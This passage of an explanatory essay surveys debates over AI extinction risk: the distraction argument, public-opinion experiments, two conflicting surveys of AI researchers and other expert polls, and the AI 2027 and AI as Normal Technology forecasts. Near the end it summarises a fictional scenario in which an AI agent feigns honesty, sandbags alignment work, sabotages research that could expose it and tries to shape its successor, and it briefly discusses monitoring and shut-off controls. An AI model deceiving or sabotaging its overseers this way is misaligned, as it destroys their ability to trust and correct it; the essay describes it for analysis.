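Richards and colleagues have a better argument, which does not depend on attention. A government might restrict the open release of AI models to keep a dangerous system away from reckless people. This could also protect the largest companies from competition and make present systems harder to inspect. In such a case, preventing extinction and reducing present harms require opposite policies, and more time or money would not remove the conflict. The two goals don't always conflict, however. Brauner and Chan (2023) argued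 in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that tackling present harms could also help to prevent extinction.

Even if concern about extinction does draw effort away from work on problems such as discrimination, the distraction could be worthwhile. Much of the dispute is about how likely extinction is. If the risk is one in a million, almost any diverted effort is a loss, but if it is one in twenty, diverting some effort may be justified, as it is when a hospital moves staff to an epidemic.

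The philosopher Huw Price thought Nature's editors had got this part badly wrong. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) set out the risk management rule that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the effect of cold on its seals. NASA's managers had aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of disaster, while its engineers put the chance at around one in 100. Where eight billion lives are at stake, Price suggested a comparison with commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights, and called even that rate a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk. People who want to set existential risk aside therefore carry a much heavier burden of proof than people who want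 to investigate it.

Price is right that a respected journal needed more than suspicion of motives to dismiss the danger. But his rule shows only that somebody should take the risk seriously, which Richards and colleagues accept. It doesn't show how much effort the risk should get. An emergency room can tolerate many false alarms about heart attacks because each one takes only a few hours. A false alarm about AI is far more damaging if attention to extinction really does leave people exposed to harm now.

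### Three arguments under examination

In 2025, Swoboda and colleagues noted that critics of existential risk mostly made their arguments in interviews and opinion pieces, and that few academics had examined them closely. They rewrote three popular arguments as premises and conclusions. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, so the group is not entirely neutral, but readers can check each step.

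As Swoboda and colleagues present the distraction argument, talk of existential risk draws attention from present harms through four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to frame the discussion around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. For each effect, the researchers asked whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

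They found weaknesses in every part of the argument. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than warnings do. Executives have long dominated debates about their own industries, and tobacco and energy companies did so by playing risks down. In 2024, California's governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. His veto is good evidence against the idea that extinction risk had taken over lawmakers' attention, although one governor doesn't represent all lawmakers.

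Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the argument is largely unsupported, though they granted that some distraction could occur. This verdict is fair for the argument they reconstructed, but their four effects leave out the simpler mechanism that Richards and colleagues proposed, in which limited time causes the distraction and no one has to manipulate anyone. Swoboda and colleagues reply to it only briefly, correctly noting that attention is not always zero-sum, but legislative time sometimes is.

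A second argument is that AI can threaten humanity's existence only if people are careless, gullible, greedy or malicious. On this view, reducing those failings would reduce the risk, and society has good reasons to do that anyway, so it has little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence. The argument largely holds for ordinary dangers. A company that tests its products properly and answers for the harm they cause will prevent many accidents, whatever anyone thinks about superintelligence.

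The conclusion fails because the first premise is either doubtful or empty. Several research groups might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous once someone combines their results. A defender can reply that the failure to coordinate was itself a human failing, but then every technological disaster counts as a human failing, and the premise is no help in deciding what to fix. Finding out which failings matter most requires studying the disasters they might lead to, which is the research the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. Swoboda and colleagues add that experts as eminent as Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about AI that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong, which is a reason to doubt a plan that relies on better human judgement.

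The remaining argument is that humanity will pass several checkpoints at which it can still stop. Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after a superintelligence exists are of little use, for reasons given earlier. They have more hope for the decision not to build one, but that works only if people can tell that they are about to build something dangerous and all the competitors then hold back. People may not be able to tell, because new abilities have appeared in models without warning and developers understand little of what happens inside them. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that competitors would hold back. No laboratory would stop for six months in response to the 2023 pause letter, when there was still little money in the technology, so they see little reason to expect restraint when there is much more.

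The ignored letter is weaker evidence than they suggest. In 2023 the laboratories saw no specific danger in the next model, and many signatories did not expect a pause. The laboratories might respond differently to a system that had visibly tried to escape control. But people do seem to need to prepare for a checkpoint by agreeing beforehand on what would count as a warning sign and who must stop when it appears. The checkpoints argument is therefore a better case for that preparation than for relaxing.

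### An experiment with headlines

The claim that extinction talk distracts the *public* is the easiest version to test, because researchers can show people headlines and ask what they think. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, which two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran online with 10,800 people between February and June 2024: one with 3,000 Americans, one with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and one with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one. The researchers preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting any data.

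Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about benefits. The control group read none. They had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in how sensational they were.

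Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked about AI's *capability*, meaning how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. They realised that this question combined a harm's probability with its severity, so in the second experiment they asked separately about *likelihood* within the next ten years and *impact* if the harm occurred. In the third, they used all three measures.

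Participants were much more worried about immediate harms. In the third experiment, every group rated AI as more capable of causing these harms than of causing an existential catastrophe, and more likely to do so. But they rated the impact of the two about the same, probably because a ten-point scale can't capture the difference between a biased hiring tool and the end of humanity, or because people did not try to picture extinction.

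These are the reported effects of reading the extinction headlines. The adjusted p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: existential risks | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
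| Capability: existential risks | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability: existential risks | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability: immediate risks | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability: immediate risks | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability: immediate risks | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood: immediate risks | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood: immediate risks | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
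| Impact: immediate risks | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact: immediate risks | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made an existential catastrophe seem more plausible, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from immediate risks, the ratings for those risks should have fallen. Six of the seven rose, and the only clearly significant change was an increase. Frightening news about one danger of AI seems to make people slightly warier of the others, if it has any effect.

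The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less if they happened, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. The effect did not reappear in the larger third experiment, where the published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way. That result is strong evidence against a fall as large as 0.42, but it does not rule out one of 0.1 or 0.2. When reporting these results, Hoes and Gilardi say they found no *consistent* evidence of distraction, which is more accurate than the flat denial in their title and discussion.

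Worry also differs from attention. A participant can give every danger a nine out of ten, but the distraction hypothesis concerns limited resources, such as a reader's time or space on a front page. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank risks, which forces a choice, and to sign a petition for responsible AI, but they based their conclusion on the three sets of ratings.

Reading about extinction does not seem to make the public stop caring about bias or lost jobs, so a simple version of the distraction hypothesis looks wrong for them. But people's reactions to five headlines on one day cannot show how years of such headlines would affect them. Hoes was careful about this in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

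### Legislators, editors and grant makers

Unlike the people in the experiment, legislators, editors and grant makers have to divide scarce resources as part of their job. A legislator may care deeply about biased algorithms and still use the committee's only free hearing for extinction. Asking how worried the legislator is would not reveal that choice. Officials also hear the same message for months from lobbyists, colleagues and newspapers.

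Hoes and Gilardi's experiment would miss any distraction that happens when editors choose stories, because the researchers decided what each group would read. In a newsroom, a story about extinction may replace one about facial recognition, which readers then never see. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the experiment's result as evidence against distraction in individuals and considers the questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention open.

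The limited evidence on institutions comes mostly from observing what happened after the spring of 2023. Swoboda and colleagues rely on material about laws, grants and Google searches that an AI governance researcher gathered that December. The researcher leaned toward the existential-risk side.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. In the same six months, members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four round tables on risk were about matters related to existential risk. Only one was about democracy, rights and fairness, which the organisers said other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle. A House of Lords committee later called apocalyptic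 fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

The grants are also evidence against the hypothesis. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, raising the yearly sum from about $114,000 to about $443,000. That same month, the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded received $1.1 million over two years, after receiving $1 million over three years in 2021. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

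The search data are harder to interpret. A statistical model of Google searches from January 2022 onwards estimated how interest in other topics changed when interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure typically varies. Interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and interest in copyright fell by 0.3, but there was no clear effect for most topics. Copyright is too broad a subject for its fall to mean much. The estimates also depend on the assumption that nothing except general interest in AI affected interest in both existential risk and the other topics, which is unlikely in a year with so much AI news.

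This evidence shows that work on immediate harms did not collapse, but not what would have happened without the two letters. ChatGPT increased interest in AI generally, and during such growth a subject can gain money and readers while still getting less than it otherwise would have. The grants went to some of the best-known critics, and the argument over extinction may have raised their profile. A foundation can also take many months to decide on a grant. The record stops at the end of 2023, before slower changes in budgets could appear.

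A later test suggests that extinction may not hold the public's attention well enough to crowd out much else. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which would move them to act. Existential risk was the least effective theme, while jobs and children did best. The study measured how well each message mobilised people, not whether one message weakened another, so it bears on distraction only indirectly. The result is a more practical problem for the people who wrote the two letters of 2023, since campaigners may generate more public pressure on AI companies by talking about jobs and children than about extinction.

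## Two surveys of AI researchers with opposite headlines

The 2016 poll of AI Fellows asked when superintelligence would arrive but not whether it would be dangerous. Two much larger surveys have since asked AI researchers about the dangers and produced opposite headlines. In January 2024, news outlets reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The following year, a team at University College London (UCL) publicised its own survey, and Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answered its title question with "Our survey suggests not".

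Both teams had written to people who publish AI research. Most of the difference comes from what they asked.

### Asking for a probability

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, ran the first survey in October 2023. It wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Of 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reported the results, first as a preprint and then in a journal in October 2025.

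Each respondent received one of three randomly chosen questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause and the time limit. Respondents also answered a broader question, in which they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

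The means for the three extinction questions come from the preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances causing" extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
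| "future AI advances causing" it "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" outcome, assuming such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. One question can produce a median of 5% and a mean of 16% when a few people give very high answers. For example, eleven researchers might answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 20, 40 and 80%. The sixth answer, 5%, is the median. The answers add up to 178, and dividing by eleven gives a mean of 16.2%. Five of the eleven gave at least 10%, which is close to the share in the real survey. The two highest answers make up two-thirds of the total. If the highest had been 99% instead of 80%, the mean would have risen to almost 18%, but the median would have stayed at 5%.

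In the second row of the table, respondents asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a median twice as high as those asked about extinction from AI by any route. The first cannot be more likely than the second, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts found the same gap in 2022, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Naming a cause probably makes a catastrophe easier to imagine, and respondents seem to have judged it more likely as a result.

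Grace and colleagues tried to avoid hearing only from worried people. Their invitation gave the subject as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk, and they paid respondents $50. They also looked up 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, and found that women, people in industry and highly cited authors were less likely to respond, but that most of these characteristics had little connection with people's answers. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so that figure was not due to people with a special interest in the subject.

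### Asking for a worry

For the second survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 randomly chosen researchers with AI papers on a large preprint server in June and July 2024. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys, about three-quarters of them from people at universities or research organisations. Most questions were multiple choice, but one was open-ended, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered it.

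The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, found it unhelpful, and then sorted the answers by hand. One researcher divided a tenth of them into 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 categories and sorted all the answers, placing an answer in up to three if it raised several concerns.

No single worry dominated. Malicious use was the main worry for 10.6% of researchers, followed by careless or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth with 3.4%, or about 126 people, which was fewer than were most worried about hype.

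That ranking depends partly on how finely the team divided the answers. Alignment and control came up in 4.0% of answers, and smaller numbers mentioned advanced AI, unspecified safety fears or human disempowerment. Together with existential risk, these categories add up to 12%, which would rival malicious use as the most common concern, although the total may count some answers twice and includes some about present systems. But grouping the answers about how people use AI also produces a larger category, since nearly a quarter of all answers mentioned malicious, mistaken, excessive or uncritical use. However one groups the answers, most researchers' main worry was something other than losing control of AI.

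The response rate was lower than in the first survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts everybody who started their survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics, puts the rate for the same survey at 4%, which counts only people whose answers O'Donovan's team analysed. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment, and they accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

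### How both results can be true

A researcher might think that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction some day and be certain that it is already spreading false information. If AI Impacts asked about extinction, this researcher would answer 5%, even if they hadn't thought about it for months, because the question requires a number.

The UCL team asks the same person what worries them most. The researcher writes "fake news", because it is happening now and is certain to continue. The question allows only one answer, so the 5% doesn't appear in the results. If AI Impacts and UCL each surveyed a hundred people like this, AI Impacts would report a median of 5% and UCL would report that nobody was most worried about extinction.

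A sceptic could use this to attack the first survey by arguing that anyone who believed in a 5% chance of eight billion deaths, or 400 million expected deaths, should have named extinction first. Some respondents probably did give AI Impacts a number they had never taken seriously. But people don't normally rank their worries by expected deaths. A driver can know that a fatal crash is the worst thing that could happen on a journey and still worry mainly about being late.

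The first survey contains evidence that the two results are compatible. Grace and colleagues asked about half of their respondents how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. False information such as deepfakes came first, and 86% said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh when ranked by extreme concern. So the group that gave extinction a median probability of 5% was more concerned about misinformation, much as UCL's respondents were.

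Researchers can be optimistic about AI and still see a substantial risk. In the UCL survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good long-run outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Karanam's "suggests not" therefore claims more than the UCL data support. The survey is good evidence that AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, but it cannot show how many are concerned about it at all, because respondents could name only one worry.

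### How the 5% became news

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* described the headlines of January 2024 as variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Such headlines make the middle of a very wide range of answers sound like an agreed estimate. They also leave out "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". AI Impacts itself warns that this omission can mislead, since some respondents may have been thinking mostly of outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future.

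The 5% figure is a median probability, but it can easily be misread as a share of researchers, as in "Only 5% of AI researchers think AI could cause extinction." That claim is badly wrong. If the other 95% had seen no risk, the median would have been zero, and in fact 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. UCL's 3% is a share of researchers, which makes the confusion more likely when the two figures appear together. A reader could easily conclude that 5% of researchers were worried in one survey and 3% in the other, and that the surveys almost agree.

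VentureBeat used the same survey for a story about dates. Respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked about every *occupation* instead, the date was 2116. The two events are nearly the same, since an occupation consists of tasks. An editor could therefore have cited the survey to say either that AI might overtake people within 25 years or that full automation was almost a century away.

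### Objections to the AI Impacts survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and that some required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at everything would eventually exist. The broad question about long-run outcomes did require that assumption, but the three questions about extinction asked only about future AI. The broad question and two of the extinction questions all had a median of 5%, so the assumption does not explain the headline figure.

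Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He objected that it invited people to speculate about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do. He has a good point, because two people who answer 5% may have completely different events in mind. However, the one question that named a mechanism, losing control, got the highest median. More specific questions would make the answers easier to interpret, but not necessarily less alarming.

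Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received funding from Open Philanthropy and other supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has campaigned on existential risk. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that she had also written about the counterarguments to AI causing extinction. AI Impacts adds that it has little reason to please any one funder because money for such work is easy to find, and that, to reduce bias, it spent about $100,000 on paying respondents. Funders' interests could still affect which questions a team thinks worth asking. The same applies to UCL. Its survey received money from Responsible AI UK, according to UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), and that research programme also published Karanam's article. O'Donovan and colleagues began their paper by criticising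 AI safety research for putting speculative risks first, and they, like AI Impacts, asked the question that suited their view of the subject.

The objection about who answers is harder to dismiss. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences, and suspected that busy senior researchers would ignore the invitation. Highly cited researchers did respond less often, but their answers were similar. Of those with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Among people with at least twenty years in their field, 48% did.

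Dietterich is himself one sceptic missing from the results. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of people who don't respond stay away because of their opinions, though it doubts the true figure is that high. If 10% of non-respondents were sceptics who would all have answered zero, and the rest resembled the respondents, the median for everyone would fall at about the 45th percentile of the actual answers, which was still 5%. A boycott of that size would not have changed the headline, though a much larger one could have.

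### Different experts, different odds

Some later surveys of other kinds of experts produced far more alarming results. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median probability of 25%, and a mean of 34%, that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The question did not mention AI, so the estimates also cover nuclear war and engineered diseases. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

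People who think AI is almost certainly safe have little reason to make a career of preventing an AI catastrophe, so a poll of safety leaders leaves out most of the people who would give low answers. This is called a selection effect. Nobody in the summit poll answered less than 5%, the median among AI authors. Selection can also lower the answers in a survey of AI authors, because researchers who expect AI to kill everyone have a reason to stop writing papers that make it more capable.

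*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll of an even more worried group, people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard University. Before the event, their median answer to a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' first question was between 40% and 60%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on questions that resolve within a few years, were much less worried. In a tournament that Karger and colleagues (2023) ran, their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%.

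| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI, nuclear and biological risk specialists in the same tournament: the AI group | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Authors of AI papers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, no time limit | 5% |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |
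| Audience at a Harvard event | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, no time limit | 40–60% |

Some of this range comes from asking about different outcomes and deadlines, but much of it probably comes from who was asked. Their knowledge of AI safety may matter too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to the field's main concepts. In the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. The arguments for danger may persuade people who study them, or people who are already worried may study them more, and a single survey cannot show which explanation is right.

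*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see the group's answers and reasons between rounds. From September to November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave 18 of these at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations took no additional precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Even with practical and affordable precautions, no risk fell below 5%.

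A catastrophe in this study could be much smaller than extinction. It could mean more than a million deaths, or financial losses above $100 billion, which a wave of cyberattacks could cause without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some risks were already causing more damage than that every year. They also let experts nominate themselves and asked them to estimate only risks in their own specialities. They acknowledge that both choices may have favoured people with above-average concern. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns, no risk was on more than 27% of the lists, so their worries were about as scattered as those of UCL's respondents.

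None of these polls replaces a broad survey of researchers, and the two broad ones are ageing. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) pointed out that UCL asked its questions before the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but late in 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) reports a more recent figure from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts. In March 2026, the site's users put the chance of complete or near extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI accounting for about three percentage points.

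### Should safety research get more priority?

AI Impacts also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now. Seventy per cent of respondents wanted it prioritised more, up from 49% in 2016. Katja Grace claimed from this in TIME that researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise such research, which overlooks the other 30%.

The survey defined safety research broadly, as any AI research aimed mainly at reducing risks instead of improving capabilities. Its examples included making systems easier to understand, mathematically checking their behaviour, policy research and work on long-term existential risk. Half of the respondents also saw an example about reducing bias, which made no significant difference to their answers. The 70% result therefore shows support for more safety research in general, but not how much of that research respondents thought should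 concern extinction.

Responses to a narrower question were more mixed. Grace and colleagues summarised Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system will carry out a request literally, even when the result is not what people meant. This is a version of the alignment problem, and 54% of respondents called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. Most also thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally consider it more valuable to work on in 2023. This reflects an old disagreement about when the research should start.

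When the safety leaders at the 2026 summit chose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% included technical safety research, and far more chose advocacy and policy. But they were deciding where their own community, which already does a lot of technical work, should put its next effort. Their answers don't contradict the 70%, who were comparing safety research with everything else society could do.

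O'Donovan and colleagues, by contrast, concluded from their survey that policymakers and researchers should work on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". The survey's ranking of worries doesn't establish this, because the most common worry is not necessarily the most neglected one.

### What the opinions are worth

A weather forecaster who gives a 5% chance of rain can check how often it rained on hundreds of such days. Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction this way. Knowing the technology does not make AI researchers good at forecasting, and their other answers give reason for caution. When Grace and colleagues asked how many years it would take for machines to have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, the combined answer was 17 years. When they instead asked for the probability at fixed dates, the combined answer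 was 34 years.

Small probabilities may be even more sensitive to wording. Karger and colleagues found that college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike. If AI researchers react similarly, their answer of 5% could reflect a belief that the risk is tiny. AI Impacts finds this unlikely because someone who meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%, and many respondents gave 10% or far more. This is a good reply to the idea that respondents chose the wrong number for a tiny risk, but it does not show that their estimates were well founded.

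A large sample doesn't solve this problem. Averaging thousands of guesses cancels out errors in different directions, but not errors that everyone shares, and AI researchers may share errors because they read many of the same papers. One possible example is their 2023 forecast that AI would write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics without human help. AI has since solved famous open problems, sometimes with people guiding it, which suggests that the researchers underestimated how quickly some abilities would arrive, but we can't tell from this whether their estimate of the danger was too high or too low.

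The surveys are more useful as evidence of what experts believe. Even if every probability in it is wrong, the AI Impacts survey refutes the claim that nobody who really understands AI worries about extinction. The wide spread of answers is also a reason to distrust extreme confidence in either direction. But a government cannot use the surveys to decide whether to plan for a risk of 1% or 20%, a difference that could change how much it should spend. AI Impacts recommends treating its figures as rough estimates that need more thorough analysis, and Dietterich, who refused to contribute to them, wants funding for research that carefully assesses each risk.

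## Two forecasts of April 2025 and how they have fared

A survey can show how likely researchers think a catastrophe is, but not how they think it would happen. In April 2025 two small teams published detailed forecasts of where AI was heading. *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, described a scenario, with dates, in which AI becomes superintelligent within a year of overtaking human programmers. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) predicted that AI would transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people would stay in control of it.

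### From automated coding to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that trains its AI agents mainly to speed up its own research. They measure this speedup with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it.

| Date in the scenario | What happens | Multiplier |
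|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 handles well-defined coding tasks | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 almost matches the best human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 outperforms the best human coders | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute anything useful | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 outperforms every human AI researcher | 50 |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | not given |

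The multiplier grows much more slowly than the workforce. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. Its algorithms improve only four times as fast, because research also needs good judgement and computing power for experiments. Overall progress speeds up even less, because better algorithms account for only about half of it. The rest comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. June's tenfold multiplier therefore makes overall progress about five times as fast.

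OpenBrain's leaders are reluctant to slow down because a Chinese competitor steals Agent-2 in February and stays close behind. Meanwhile, the training goes wrong because OpenBrain rewards its agents mainly for succeeding at difficult tasks and can reward honesty only where it can check the answer. Agent-4 learns to appear honest and treats safety rules as obstacles. It quietly sabotages the research most likely to expose it and tries to make its successor serve Agent-4's aims.

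The safety team becomes suspicious when adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some alignment tasks, as if it had been trying to do them badly. This evidence is circumstantial. After someone leaks it to the New York Times, a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In one ending the committee presses ahead and AI later wipes out humanity, while in the other it slows down and people keep control. Kokotajlo and colleagues prefer the slowdown but do not offer either ending as a plan.

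### Where the year came from

Kokotajlo and colleagues based their date for the superhuman coder largely on measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR rates a software task by how long it would take a skilled person. The length of task AI could handle had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and about every four months since. If the trend kept accelerating, by March 2027 AI would be 80% reliable at tasks that take a person years. The forecasters then allowed for the difference between METR's test tasks and real work.

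For each step after that, they estimated how long people alone would need and then shortened the time to reflect AI's help. If people would need four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, and AI made the work ten times as fast, the step would take about five months. Each step speeds up the next, so a mistake in an early estimate of the speedup affects every later date.

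The team also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people acted out how events might unfold, and collected comments from more than 100 people. These helped make the story coherent, but not necessarily likely. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledged that their forecast was much less certain after 2026, and that AI's progress from research engineer to superintelligence might be up to five times faster or slower than they described.

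Lifland recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. By publication, that median had moved to 2028. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely single year. He suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that the team expected events to move more slowly in about four cases out of five. Lifland's own median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2031.

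### The case for a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they do not mean that AI is unimportant. Their argument starts from the long path between a new capability and its effects on society. In slides that share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan illustrates the stages with programming. The language model is an invention, a code editor built on it is a product, and people learn only later to make simple apps with it and change how they work.

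Different factors limit the speed of each stage. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. Self-driving cars needed years of practice on real roads, because mistakes there can kill people. Narayanan's figures for generative AI show a similar gap. About 40% of American adults had used it, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

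Tests of AI models can hide this gap. Narayanan and Kapoor object that an exam score measures progress in methods rather than usefulness at work. Passing a bar exam is impressive, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions.

They also separate capability from *power*, the ability to change the world. An AI system might be capable of running an electricity grid, but it has no power over the grid until somebody connects it. People can therefore limit what a system can do without first making sure its aims are right. They can audit and monitor it, give it access only to what its job requires, and install automatic shut-offs. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor said controlling AI without solving alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

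They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. Human ability has always depended on tools, so they think AI should be compared with trained people who also use AI. They made the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform such people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

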